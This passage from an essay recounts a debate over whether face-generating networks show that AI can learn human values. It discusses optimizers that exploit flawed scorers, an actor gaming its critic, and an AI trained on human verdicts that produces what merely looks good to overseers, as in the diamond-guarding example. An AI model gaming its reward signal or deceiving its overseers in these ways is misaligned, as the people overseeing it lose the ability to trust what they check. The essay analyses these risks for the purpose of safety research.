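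Nor does a limit stay fixed if the planner learns from its own output. The defender wanted the generator to keep training on courses of events that it had imagined for itself, so that it could learn to do new things, and granted that this would bias it towards its target unless somebody corrected for it. The size of the bias follows from the formula. If a generator learns its own guided samples perfectly and uses the result as the new $p$, then after $k$ rounds it produces images in proportion to

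$p_0(x)\,c(x)^{kw}$,

where $p_0$ is the original generator. Two hundred rounds at a weight of 1 have the same effect as a single round at a weight of 200, which is enough for the grotesques in the example to overtake the portraits. Nobody has to turn up the dial on purpose.

The defender's best argument is that an unrealistic face corresponds to an unrealistic plan, which fails when the AI tries it. On this view, a dangerous plan corresponds to a realistic picture of the wrong thing, such as a corpse when somebody asked for a happy child, and the remedy is a better recognizer. This is correct for plans that depend on impossible events. But "unrealistic" can mean either impossible or merely improbable. Static is extremely improbable as a photograph, yet anyone can print it. A plan can likewise be unlike anything people have ever proposed and still work.

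A plan can also be dangerous and still be quite typical. Ege Erdil, another critic of Grace's post, made this point about the quantilizer, a proposal to limit an AI to actions that are reasonably probable under some model of what people do. He noted that such a model would give "Build a machine that maximizes expected utility" a fairly high probability, because a person might well try it.

### Rare failures and who can check

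Erdil and Fernandez also recorded a conversation about Grace's post. Erdil accepted that the generated faces look right, but thought that clearly no one would connect that network to an arbitrarily powerful optimizer and let it pursue faces, because of how often the network fails and how bad each failure would be.

He guessed that one or two in a million pictures from the website would look very wrong. This hardly matters for a face generator, because a bad picture does no harm and even helps developers improve the generator. With a powerful AI, that sort of correction might not be possible, since one mistake could be the last. Fernandez, who had started from about a 70% chance that any given superintelligence would aim at a worthless world, said he would be happy with one failure in a million. Erdil answered that the world will run many such systems on many decisions. If each decision has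 an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a million decisions give a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

Fernandez's reassurance depends on the failures being random, like bad draws from the generator, but optimization makes them more likely to be chosen. Suppose one candidate plan in a million is a disaster that the scorer rates above everything else. An AI that considers one plan per decision chooses the disaster once in a million decisions. If it considers 1,000 plans and takes the best, it chooses the disaster about once in 1,000 decisions, and with a million plans it chooses it 63% of the time.

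By contrast, a one-in-a-million failure that the scorer rates poorly is almost never chosen, and more search makes it rarer still. The outcome therefore depends on whether the scorer rates failures highly. Hong's team found that their image scorers mostly showed little preference between faultless and flawed images. The human-preference network scored the faultless image higher in only 108 of 202 pairs.

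Both men thought the analogy's main weakness was that people can't judge a plan for the world as reliably as a drawing of a face. People judge face drawings almost perfectly, so a network can learn from their verdicts. Fernandez gave the example of guarding a diamond, where every camera image might look fine after the diamond has gone. An AI trained on human verdicts could learn to produce whatever looks good to people. Fernandez then said that the problem had moved from the complexity of human values to eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows about a situation even when people can't check.

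Gaziv's experiment, in which altered photographs changed people's answers after a very brief look, slightly qualifies the claim about faces. People are still excellent judges of pictures when they have time to look, and the image experiments depend on that. Researchers could tell at a glance that the static was a failure. Nobody could judge a strange plan for human flourishing that way, so engineers who ran the cat test on one might be unable to interpret the result.

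Fernandez thought Soares's reply had "pretty much killed" the face argument, and Erdil was pretty sure that maximizing the discriminator would not produce a face. Erdil based this partly on a talk he remembered about designing proteins. The speaker described training a network to predict a property of proteins and then searching for the protein with the highest predicted value, which gives garbage.

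### Three questions in one thread

People in the thread often answered a different question from the one asked. They confused three in particular: whether a network has learned the concept, whether the readout of the concept remains accurate under maximization, and whether a capable AI would maximize it.

Grace's faces show that the generator has learned in great detail what faces look like, without anyone having to list the parts. How reassuring this is depends on what people were worried about, and the commenters disagreed about that too. Years earlier, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more capable machines as their values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a recognizer more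 accurate than any person wouldn't mistake them for human happiness.

Some commenters insisted that Yudkowsky's point had always been that an AI would understand human values and not care about them. Others quoted a 2008 passage in which he said the real problem was communicating categories such as "good", which no set of training examples can fully specify. Modern networks are good news if the difficulty was getting an AI to learn human values, but they matter less if it was getting the AI to care about them. They still matter to a plan like Byrnes's, in which engineers need the AI to have the concept before they can attach any value to it.

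Hibbard's reply shows why learning a concept doesn't guarantee that maximizing its readout will produce an example of it. A network's high accuracy on real faces is little evidence of how it will classify molecular smileys, just as accuracy on real digits didn't stop Nguyen's network from classifying static as digits. A generator alone doesn't supply a readout that would work under maximization, because it produces faces without ranking all possible images by how face-like they are.

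Grace's defender replied that developers don't have to leave the recognizer frozen. They can retrain it as the planner improves and test plans in a simulation first. Another commenter pointed out that a common kind of reinforcement learning already has this structure, with one network that acts and a second, the critic, that scores it. When the human labels stop, nothing corrects the critic, and the actor can exploit it. Retraining helps, but it didn't make Nguyen's digit networks or the adversarially trained classifiers impossible to fool.

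Pictures provide very little evidence about whether a capable AI would maximize its readout, because that is a question about agents. Grace doubts that it would. She notes that full maximization is computationally impossible, so every real system only approximates it. She imagines a machine made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", that reliably tidies a house and never looks for strange new ways to do so. Buyers might prefer such machines, since a strong maximizer with slightly wrong instructions would cause them trouble long before it threatened anyone else. She observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

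Her critics answered that imitating typical behaviour can't take an AI beyond human performance, and that developers who want more will turn to reinforcement learning or heavy search. One commenter noted that tree search, which explores many sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones, is far better than a diffusion planner at finding rare, very valuable plans. Tree search is also misled by errors in the world model it searches, because it optimizes too hard for the model to stay accurate. The defender thought that tree search would never scale to general intelligence. Soares's own answer, the first of four in his tweet, was that systems that don't optimize can exist but won't matter.
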